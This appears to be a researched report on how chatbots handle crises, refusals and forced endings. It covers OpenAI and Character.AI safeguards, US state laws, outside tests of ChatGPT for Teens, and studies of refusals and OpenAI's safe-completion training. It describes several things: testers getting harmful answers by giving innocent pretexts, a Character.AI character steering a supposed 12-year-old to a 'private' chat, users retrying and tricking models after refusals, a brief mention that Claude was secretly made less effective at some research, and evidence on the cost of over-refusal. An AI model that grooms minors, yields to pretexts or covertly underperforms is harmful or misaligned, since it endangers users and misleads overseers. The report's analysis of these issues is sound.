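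Routing a conversation to another model lets the user keep writing in the same thread, but the earlier model's replies remain part of the new model's input. If the earlier model has agreed with a delusion for an hour, the new one has to contradict those replies in the same conversation. OpenAI has not published a comparison of routing with starting a new conversation.

OpenAI is stricter when the danger is to other people. It may tell the police about an imminent threat to others, but in 2025 it did not report self-harm to them, for privacy reasons. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, reports that since July the company has also told parents with linked accounts when it removes a teenager for breaking its rules on violence.

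OpenAI has tried to involve someone the user knows when there is a risk of self-harm. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to their child's can get a warning in some high-risk situations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to be notified when they might need support. This answers part of O'Donnell's complaint, because a friend or parent can do things that a chatbot cannot. These features work only if the user has such a person and the system sends the message.

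### Character.AI's closed chats

Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, went further than OpenAI and barred minors from an entire type of conversation. Megan Garcia had sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters.

Around the time of the lawsuit, the company added a pop-up that directed users to a suicide crisis line when they used certain phrases about self-harm. That December it announced a separate model for teenagers, filters on both users' messages and characters' replies, and a notification after an hour of use. None of these measures ended a chat, and a character can continue after a filter removes a single message. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old. When Character.AI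 filtered a message during a sexual exchange, the character tried to move the supposed child to a "private" chat.

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited minors to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower the limit gradually. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company also introduced age checks, since minors could otherwise avoid the ban by entering a false date of birth.

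This measure depends on the user's age, so it needs no classifier for suicidal language and cannot miss a crisis expressed in unusual words. But it also ended the harmless chats of every teenager on the app. Meetali Jain, a lawyer whose organisation represents families suing the company, welcomed the move but complained that Character.AI had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent on it. The gradual limit was presumably meant to soften that effect. No published figures show how the teenagers fared afterwards, although this was probably the largest natural experiment on the question until the Chinese companies removed their personas in 2026.

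Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" and that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) links the filing to the many claims against the company. It is unclear how much the loss of its teenage users contributed.

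*An Update on Character.ai* (2026), published while the app was still running, said that the platform would be wound down if no suitable buyer came forward. That would end every remaining conversation at once, including those of adults who depend on a character. A sale is also a problem because, according to Brinsa, the opening bid of $10 million for the app and its chat histories depends on a court order allowing the buyer to receive the chats without asking users again. The company expected to complete the sale by early December.

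### What American laws require

American states have mostly favored letting the conversation continue, or at least have not required companies to end it. Their laws on companion chatbots require companies to have a plan for users who mention suicide and to refer them to a crisis service. China's 2026 measures contain milder versions of these requirements.

| State law | Crisis referral | Timed reminders | In force |
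|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Yes | Every three hours, that the user is talking to an AI | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Yes | Every three hours for known minors, including a suggestion to take a break | 1 January 2026 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Yes, and further intervention if the user continues | Every three hours for likely minors, including a suggestion to take a break | 1 January 2027 |
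| Washington, HB 2225 | Yes, also for eating disorders | Every three hours, or hourly for minors, that the user is talking to an AI | 1 January 2027 |

The details come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), which covers New York, and Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) adds Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island, whose laws also require a protocol and a referral. Most of the reminders these seven states require come every three hours, though in Idaho and Nebraska only for minors. Connecticut requires hourly reminders for minors.

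According to their text or the summaries, none of these laws requires a company to end a conversation or make anyone take a break. Users can dismiss a reminder to pause.

The Californian law doesn't require a companion chatbot to stop talking to a suicidal user if the company maintains a protocol on suicide. A company without a protocol must "prevent a companion chatbot on its companion chatbot platform from engaging with users", which would shut down the service.

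Another clause could still push companies in that direction. From July 2027 they must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". A cautious lawyer might read this as a reason to block the whole subject, especially as people can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them. A company that did so would still have to provide a referral, so the user might receive a phone number and no further reply.

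Oregon's law comes closest to addressing O'Donnell's concern about people who keep talking after a referral. It requires companies to use clinical best practices to decide how the chatbot "provides additional intervention" for someone who continues to express suicidal thoughts. The law doesn't define "additional intervention," and Gluck notes that it is unclear whether companies must do more than provide resources. A timeout or a call to a human might count if clinicians recommended it.

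The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which may include general assistants such as ChatGPT. Oregon's law covers only chatbots that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics, and sustain a personal dialogue. A student who tells a general chatbot about suicidal thoughts while using it for homework might therefore have more legal protection in California than in Oregon.

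### Whether the safeguards work

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced in August 2026 that ChatGPT would automatically give users a version with stronger protections if they said they were 13 to 17 or its system estimated that they were under 18. Two American organisations have since tested that version.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the new version missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought it should have made. It also fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of five severe harms. It still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections had worsened since the launch.

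The testers also found that ChatGPT still encouraged teenagers to keep talking. Bot Mutiny's summary, *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), says the chatbot had largely stopped ending replies with a question but still invited teenagers to continue in other ways, even in crises. The argument against ending the conversation doesn't require these invitations, because a chatbot can stay available to a suicidal teenager and still encourage them to go and find an adult.

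OpenAI disputed the findings, saying the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work. The institute takes money from the AI industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence. The institute's director, Tom Siegel, recommends in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that teenagers not use the product at all.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm ran a smaller test between 13 and 16 October. According to Brinsa, its researchers set up four accounts for supposed 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account. From each account they asked the chatbot the same 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, starting a new conversation for every question. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful.

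The researchers then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the 71 safe answers, often giving ChatGPT an innocent reason for asking. They got harmful answers in another 49 cases (69% of the 71), which brought the total to 98 of 120 (82%).

The researchers chose difficult questions and kept pressing, so these figures don't estimate how often teenagers get harmful answers. The 41% is also based on just 30 questions. The follow-up is more worrying, because a distressed teenager may well keep asking. It also supports O'Donnell's claim that people can easily get past a redirection.

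Some of the harmful answers included crisis resources. Such answers would count as safeguards that worked in the referral counts that California will collect from July 2027. Those counts also will not show how many people needed a referral and did not get one.

The two tests produced different results on warnings to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute received no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, even when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts. Alerts arrived only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the institute suspected that alerts depend on accumulated history. But in the October test, the British and Irish parents got a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide, on accounts the researchers had left alone for as little as a day. The American and Canadian parents heard nothing for at least five days after testing ended,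 so account age can't be the whole explanation. A small team of human reviewers decides whether to contact a parent, and outsiders cannot see which conversations reach them.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) repeats the center's statement that parents received no warning in almost all cases. That sounds worse than two out of four parents receiving no warning, but the center was probably counting conversations. The test produced three alerts, all about suicide and self-harm and none about eating disorders.

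Age estimation failed as well. The institute's testers registered some accounts as adults and told ChatGPT over many days that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) that parents would not notice how little had changed. The failure to switch may also matter legally. California's extra duties apply when a company "knows" that a user is a minor, but Oregon requires only reason to believe it, which a user's own statement seems to provide. Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety.

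OpenAI reported better results from its own tests. In October 2025, it said that a new version of GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. This figure is hard to compare with results from outside tests because OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and tested a model it has since replaced.

OpenAI did stop the user in one case. During the follow-up round, the Irish parent got a second alert that the company would temporarily pause the teenager's account, and the researchers could not finish their questions. They counted the unfinished attempts as safe. A real 13-year-old would have lost access to ChatGPT, which is close to what O'Donnell proposed, but a parent would also have known that something was wrong and could have helped. The American and Canadian accounts went through the same questions without a pause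 or a warning.

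## What experiments show about refusals, partial answers and cut-offs

Nobody seems to have tested forced endings by closing some chats at random and leaving others open, either with ordinary users or with people in crisis. Researchers have tested how people respond when a chatbot refuses, misunderstands, or gives only part of an answer, and have searched logs of real conversations to see what users do next. Any conclusions about forced endings have to be inferred from these results.

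The missing experiment would be difficult to run. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that a fair test of a refusal policy requires a company to answer some risky requests on purpose, and that businesses building on another company's model cannot adjust how often it refuses. A company could test forced endings on harmless chats without answering risky requests, but it would cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

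### How people rate a refusal

People find a refusal most annoying when it is short and gives no reason. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of this, one on requests the model was unable to fulfil and one on requests its rules restricted. Participants, who numbered about 105 according to Kireyev, rated four styles of denial: brief with no explanation, factual, diverting the user to something else, and opinionated. They rated the brief denial significantly more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

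None of the four refusal styles closed the conversation. Bing's stock sentence about preferring not to continue resembled the worst-rated style, and Bing also closed the chat, so the complaints are unsurprising. The study can't show how much of the annoyance came from the wording and how much from losing the chat.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, added partial answers to the comparison. In their study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight exchanges. For each exchange, participants read a question for a chatbot and imagined asking it for a given reason, either harmless or harmful. For example, they might imagine asking for classic jokes as a humorist working on a coffee-table book, or to turn the jokes into something offensive. They then read a prewritten reply in one of five styles and rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness,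 satisfaction and frustration.

| Style | What the reply did | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Gave everything the user asked for | Best |
| Partial answer | Gave general information and left out usable details | Less than half the drop in positive ratings that a flat refusal caused |
| Refusal with a reason | Declined and explained why | In between, with an advantage on transparency |
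| Redirection | Declined and offered a related, safer topic | In between |
| Flat refusal | Declined and said nothing more | Worst |

Participants' ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what they expected. Their imagined motive had almost no effect by itself. Participants playing someone with harmful plans still preferred full answers, and they reacted worse to a refusal than those with a harmless motive did, so a low rating doesn't prove that a refusal was a mistake.

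Zheng and colleagues defined partial answers as deliberately vague replies that never admit to withholding anything, so some participants may have rated them highly because they did not notice a refusal. An honest partial answer, which says what it leaves out, might do less well. Participants also rated each reply as soon as they had read it, before they could find out that it was too vague to use. When Anthropic secretly made Claude less effective at some AI research, users objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction.

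The participants were also playing a role, and each exchange was a single question and reply. *Beyond the Single Turn*, a 2026 paper on mental-health support, treats refusals as experiences within a longer interaction, which is closer to how most people encounter them.

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand, trained a classifier on them, and applied it to nearly 50,000 comparisons. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time, refusals over a lack of ability or information won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Ethical refusals won 4% of the time when compared with an ordinary reply.

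The penalty was smaller when the request was clearly sensitive, for instance because it involved something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and responded to what the user had written. Chatbot Arena results probably overstate the penalty in one respect, because voters saw the refusal next to a rival's answer, which a person using one chatbot would not see.

People also prefer a wrong answer to none. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each, with replies that were correct, wrong, or refusals. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw two or four, either with or without a reason. On a five-point satisfaction scale, an unexplained refusal scored about 1.2, barely above the minimum. Participants were more satisfied with wrong answers, although they recognised them as less accurate than correct ones.

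Giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 when participants saw only two refusals. When they saw four, the score rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. The refusals also did not lead participants to rate the chatbot's other answers as more accurate.

Nahar and colleagues studied refusals for lack of information, and Pasch's figures suggest that people react worse to refusals on ethical grounds. If the pattern holds for safety checks, an explanation will help a user who triggers a check once a year but do little for a historian or virologist who triggers one every afternoon, because their problem is how often they are stopped.

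Some of these results may already be dated, because models now refuse differently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) counted 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, 72% of them identical, whereas newer models vary their wording and give reasons. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models from 2025 or earlier rarely gave partial answers. The reward models they tested, which score replies during training, often ranked partial answers last, so training pushed models away from the kind of refusal people disliked least.

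### Why the last failure counts most

A chatbot can lose a user's trust by failing as well as by refusing, and the timing of the failure matters. In an online experiment reported in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) had 257 people carry out tasks with a prototype chatbot for banking and insurance. The chatbot failed to understand them on the first, second or third task, or on none. Half the conditions used important tasks and half used minor ones, selected with the help of 63 other people. Participants reported their emotions and how much they trusted the chatbot, for each task and overall.

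The more recent the failure, the less people trusted the chatbot overall. Their emotions and their trust on individual tasks recovered after a failure if the chatbot then completed another task. Surprisingly, the importance of the tasks made no difference to the final ratings.

Følstad and colleagues did not test refusals or endings, and a chatbot that misunderstands a question about insurance seems incompetent rather than disapproving. But the timing effect is relevant to a forced ending, because the chatbot has no later task in that conversation in which to regain the user's trust. That trust might recover in the same way if the user opens a new chat and gets help there. If so, an ending would damage trust most when the new chat also fails, as it did for the Claude user whose vaccine question paused two sessions in a row.

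### How an Alexa chatbot calmed abusive users

*Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) provides the best evidence on changing what users do, as opposed to how they feel. The researchers studied Chirpy Cardinal, a Stanford University chatbot that people could talk to through Amazon's Alexa. More than 10% of its conversations contained offensive language, and the researchers collected 13,276 of these between May and August 2020. When a user said something offensive, the bot chose one of eight strategies and used it for the rest of the conversation.

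| Strategy | Conversations | User offended again | Turns until the next offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the subject ("I'd rather not talk about that") | 1,724 | 92% | 1.0 |
| Declines, using the user's name | 867 | 94% | 1.0 |
| Asks why the user said it | 1,755 | 95% | 1.1 |
| Asks why, using the user's name | 836 | 95% | 1.3 |
| Declines and changes the subject | 1,759 | 47% | 7.3 |
| Criticises the remark and changes the subject | 1,859 | 47% | 6.8 |
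| Sympathises and changes the subject | 1,814 | 43% | 6.7 |
| Declines, uses the name and changes the subject | 860 | 41% | 8.6 |

Changing the subject halved the rate of repeated offences, whatever else the bot said. Asking "So, who's your favorite musician?" gave people something else to respond to. Without such a question, nearly everyone who offended again did so in their next remark. The other differences were small. Sympathy did better than simply declining by about 3.5 percentage points, and the researchers say they need more data to confirm this. The bot could use a name only if the user had given one, and people who give their names may behave differently anyway.

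When a change of subject did stop the abuse, the conversation continued for another 12 to 16 turns on average. An assistant that ended the chat at the first insult would have lost those turns. This supports Anthropic's rule that Claude must try to redirect an abusive user several times before ending a chat. A bare refusal did almost nothing to stop the abuse.

The study did not test ending the conversation. A user cannot offend again in a closed conversation, so the rate of repeat offences there would always be zero. A useful test would measure whether the user opens another conversation and does the same thing. The results also may not apply to someone who wants dangerous information. A question about music can distract a person swearing at Alexa, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon will probably still want them afterwards.

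Stanford's summary of the research also warns about copying the method. Most voice assistants have a female voice by default, and more than half of the offensive remarks were sexual. If a female voice always responds to such remarks by changing the subject, people could form unreasonable expectations of how women react to abuse.

### What users do after a refusal

Researchers can use logs, but not ratings, to see whether people keep using a chatbot. However, people who make risky requests may be quicker to leave whatever the reply, so simply comparing refused and answered messages could overstate the effect of refusals. Kireyev avoided this problem by using the fact that the same model sometimes refuses a message and sometimes answers it, largely by chance. He matched refused messages with nearly identical ones that the same model had answered, and checked whether the user sent another message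 in that conversation.

The data came from two public collections of chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and covered 15 models. Kireyev analysed each model separately for each group of users, which gave 13 combinations with enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. The matching made a large difference for some models. For Koala, the simple comparison showed a drop of 21 points, but after matching the drop was 3 points, which could have been chance.

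The drop was largest for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, at 17.4 points. It was 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. Short refusals from the November version drove away more people than long ones (16.6 points against 9.6). This agrees with the experiments on wording, although the long refusals may have answered different requests.

Other users stay and try again. In WildChat's sample of riskier conversations, 41% of those who continued after a refusal from GPT-3.5 Turbo had the model try again without adding any text. Of the remaining follow-ups, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request, so about 87% of all follow-ups were further attempts to get the same thing. Attempts to trick the model made up 17.3% of follow-ups with text after a refusal, compared with 4.6% after an answer. This group was unusually persistent, and retries without added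 text were rare everywhere else.

A refusal can therefore stop some people, including many with a legitimate question, while the most determined keep trying. Ending the conversation prevents further attempts in the same thread, but it also prevents people from clarifying an innocent request. Those who have already tried several times are presumably the least likely to mind opening another chat.

This evidence doesn't show whether or how users start again after a conversation ends. Kireyev counts a user who sends nothing more as having left the conversation, but that user may have given up, found the answer elsewhere, or rephrased the question in a new chat. Researchers could follow people between chats using the coded user identifiers in WildChat's logs. Until someone does, the only accounts of how people start again are anecdotes, such as those on Microsoft's forums.

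A long conversation isn't necessarily a good sign either. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which combined chat transcripts with users' judgements of whether a conversation had succeeded, reports an average of 6.11 user messages in failed conversations and 3.12 in successful ones, with medians of four and two. These were failures of any kind, not specifically refusals. Users who got a poor reply had to repair the conversation, switch to another tool, or give up, and one stopped because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting".

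These figures suggest that limits on length have an unintended effect. If failing conversations run longer, a five-turn cap will end a larger share of them than of successful ones. It will cut off some people while they are still trying to fix the conversation, but others will be better off starting again.

Leaving the product altogether is harder to measure than leaving a chat. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures came after a single failure to make progress, and 90% after three or fewer. These figures cover only the users who left, so they don't show how likely a user is to leave after a failure.

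Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to model how people choose between chatbots that sometimes refuse, and to estimate where people with risky requests might go. Commercial models with private weights gave better answers but refused more, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. The estimates suggest that if every company had to follow the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated in favour of the private models.

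The estimates come from choices between two replies, and the data include no cancelled subscriptions. But if the estimates are right, a strict chatbot prevents less harm than its own statistics suggest, because users take some of the requests it refuses to a laxer one. Ending the conversation would presumably have the same effect, perhaps a stronger one, since the user has to start a new conversation anyway.

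### Safe completion: judging the reply instead of the request

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe completion, its method for teaching models to give partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the training of earlier models, which learned to answer fully when a request seemed harmless and refuse when it seemed harmful.

This fails when the same information has good and bad uses. In an example from the paper, a user asks for exact electrical specifications for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Either a fireworks technician or someone building a bomb might need them. OpenAI's older model o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same information slightly more bluntly. The decision depended on the wording, and an attacker can reword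 a request more easily than a technician can guess which wording o3 will accept.

Safe completion changes two stages of training. In the first, the model learns from examples in which it consults written safety rules and then chooses between a full answer, a partial answer that stays general, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. The examples omit the text of the rules, so the model has to learn to apply them from memory.

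In the second stage, the model writes replies and two other models score them. One gives a safety score *s* and the other a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering relevant alternatives and a clear explanation. The helpfulness score is multiplied by the safety score, so a seriously unsafe reply scores zero however useful it is, and a safe reply that helps nobody scores very low. The following invented figures illustrate this for the pyrotechnics question.

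| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and safe next steps | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The last row shows a weakness of the formula. A reply that breaks the rules slightly can earn more than one that follows them if it is sufficiently more helpful. In this example, the safe reply earns more only if the overly detailed reply's safety score is below about 0.67. The method therefore depends on how much the scoring model marks down borderline replies.

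OpenAI also rewrote its rules on illegal activity so that ChatGPT considers whether its reply would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing. ChatGPT may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not usable instructions. The model should still refuse if someone states plainly that they want to hurt people or destroy a building, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

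### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users on sensitive subjects, with four replies to each. In a controlled comparison, two models differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completion was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. In a second comparison, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differed in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to safe completion.

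When the new models gave an unsafe reply, it tended to be less dangerous, an improvement that a count of failures would miss. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies could have led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Helpfulness improved too, by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious requests in the controlled comparison. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which by definition gives a flat refusal the lowest score. Judgements from outside reviewers who did not use the scale are better evidence. Three to five reviewers compared the replies to each of 2,000 requests about illegal activity, without knowing which model had written them.

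| Comparison | Older method: safe | Safe completion: safe | Older method: more helpful | Safe completion: more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers called the remaining pairs equally helpful. They also tended to prefer safe completion when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together.

OpenAI designed, ran and published these tests. The reviewers were not the users who had made the requests, so the results don't show whether those users would have reworded the question, left, or come back the next day. The results also concern one reply at a time. Someone could ask a series of questions, get a harmless partial answer to each, and put the answers together. OpenAI notes in the paper that attackers often start with general discussion and move towards specifics. A reply that is safe by itself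 may not be safe as the tenth in a series, so a company using partial answers still needs to check the whole conversation.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method changes only what the model says when it refuses, not whether it refuses.

### One question and three reactions

The pyrotechnics question shows how the reactions differ in their effects on users. Suppose a technician and an attacker both send it, in the same words, after twenty messages of ordinary planning for an outdoor event.

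When the chatbot ends the conversation, the technician and the attacker both lose their twenty messages. The technician has to open a new chat and rebuild the plan, and may never find out which sentence caused the problem. The attacker didn't need the earlier messages and can ask again in a new chat with a more innocent story. Unless the system also keeps a count for each account, the forced ending hurts the technician more than the attacker.

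A flat refusal doesn't stop the user from pursuing the same plan. The technician can explain the licence and the venue, but the attacker can invent both. If the model judges mainly by wording, as o3 did, either may then get the complete answer. Refusing is better for the technician than ending the conversation, but it doesn't distinguish the technician from the attacker any better.

In its actual reply, GPT-5 declined to give the specifications and explained why. It then referred the user to fire-safety standards, the manufacturer's data and certified equipment, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. The technician lacks the figures but knows where to get them, from people who can check a licence. The attacker gets little of use, and neither user has to start again. GPT-5 could give this reply without determining which of them was asking.

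The partial answer works well here because a safe source exists for the missing details. It would be less useful to a virologist whose question has no safe general version, or to someone who asks a chatbot to keep playing an abusive character, since there may be no harmless part of that request to fulfill.

### What carries over to forced endings

None of these studies tested a forced ending. Wester, Zheng, Pasch, Nahar, Kireyev and their colleagues studied refusals, Zheng's and OpenAI's teams also studied partial answers, and the Stanford researchers compared replies to abuse. The banking experiment and *MonitrLLM* dealt with failures. The study by Ensign and colleagues involved models leaving conversations, but it measured the models' choices, not people's reactions.

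Of these findings, the dislike of unexplained refusals probably applies best to forced endings. A forced ending includes a refusal and also takes away the thread, so it would be odd if people minded it less, all else being equal. The effect sizes do not carry over, because a 17-point drop in the share of users who continue has no equivalent when nobody can continue, and a satisfaction score of 1.2 out of 5 leaves hardly any room for an ending to score lower.

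*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* describes users stuck in a dead end of repeated refusals. They might prefer that the chatbot end the conversation early, since this could save them time, but only if it gives them a clear message and an easy way to take their work with them. Bing's users got neither in February 2023, so their reaction is a poor guide to how people would respond to a well-designed ending.

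Companies could find out without closing any chats at random. A classifier usually scores each message, and the system ends the chat when the score passes a threshold. Conversations just above and just below that threshold should be very similar, except that some ended and others continued. A company that ends conversations could use the logs it already holds to follow both groups of users for the next week, including into new chats, and measure how many reworded the request, how many abandoned it, and how many stopped using the product.
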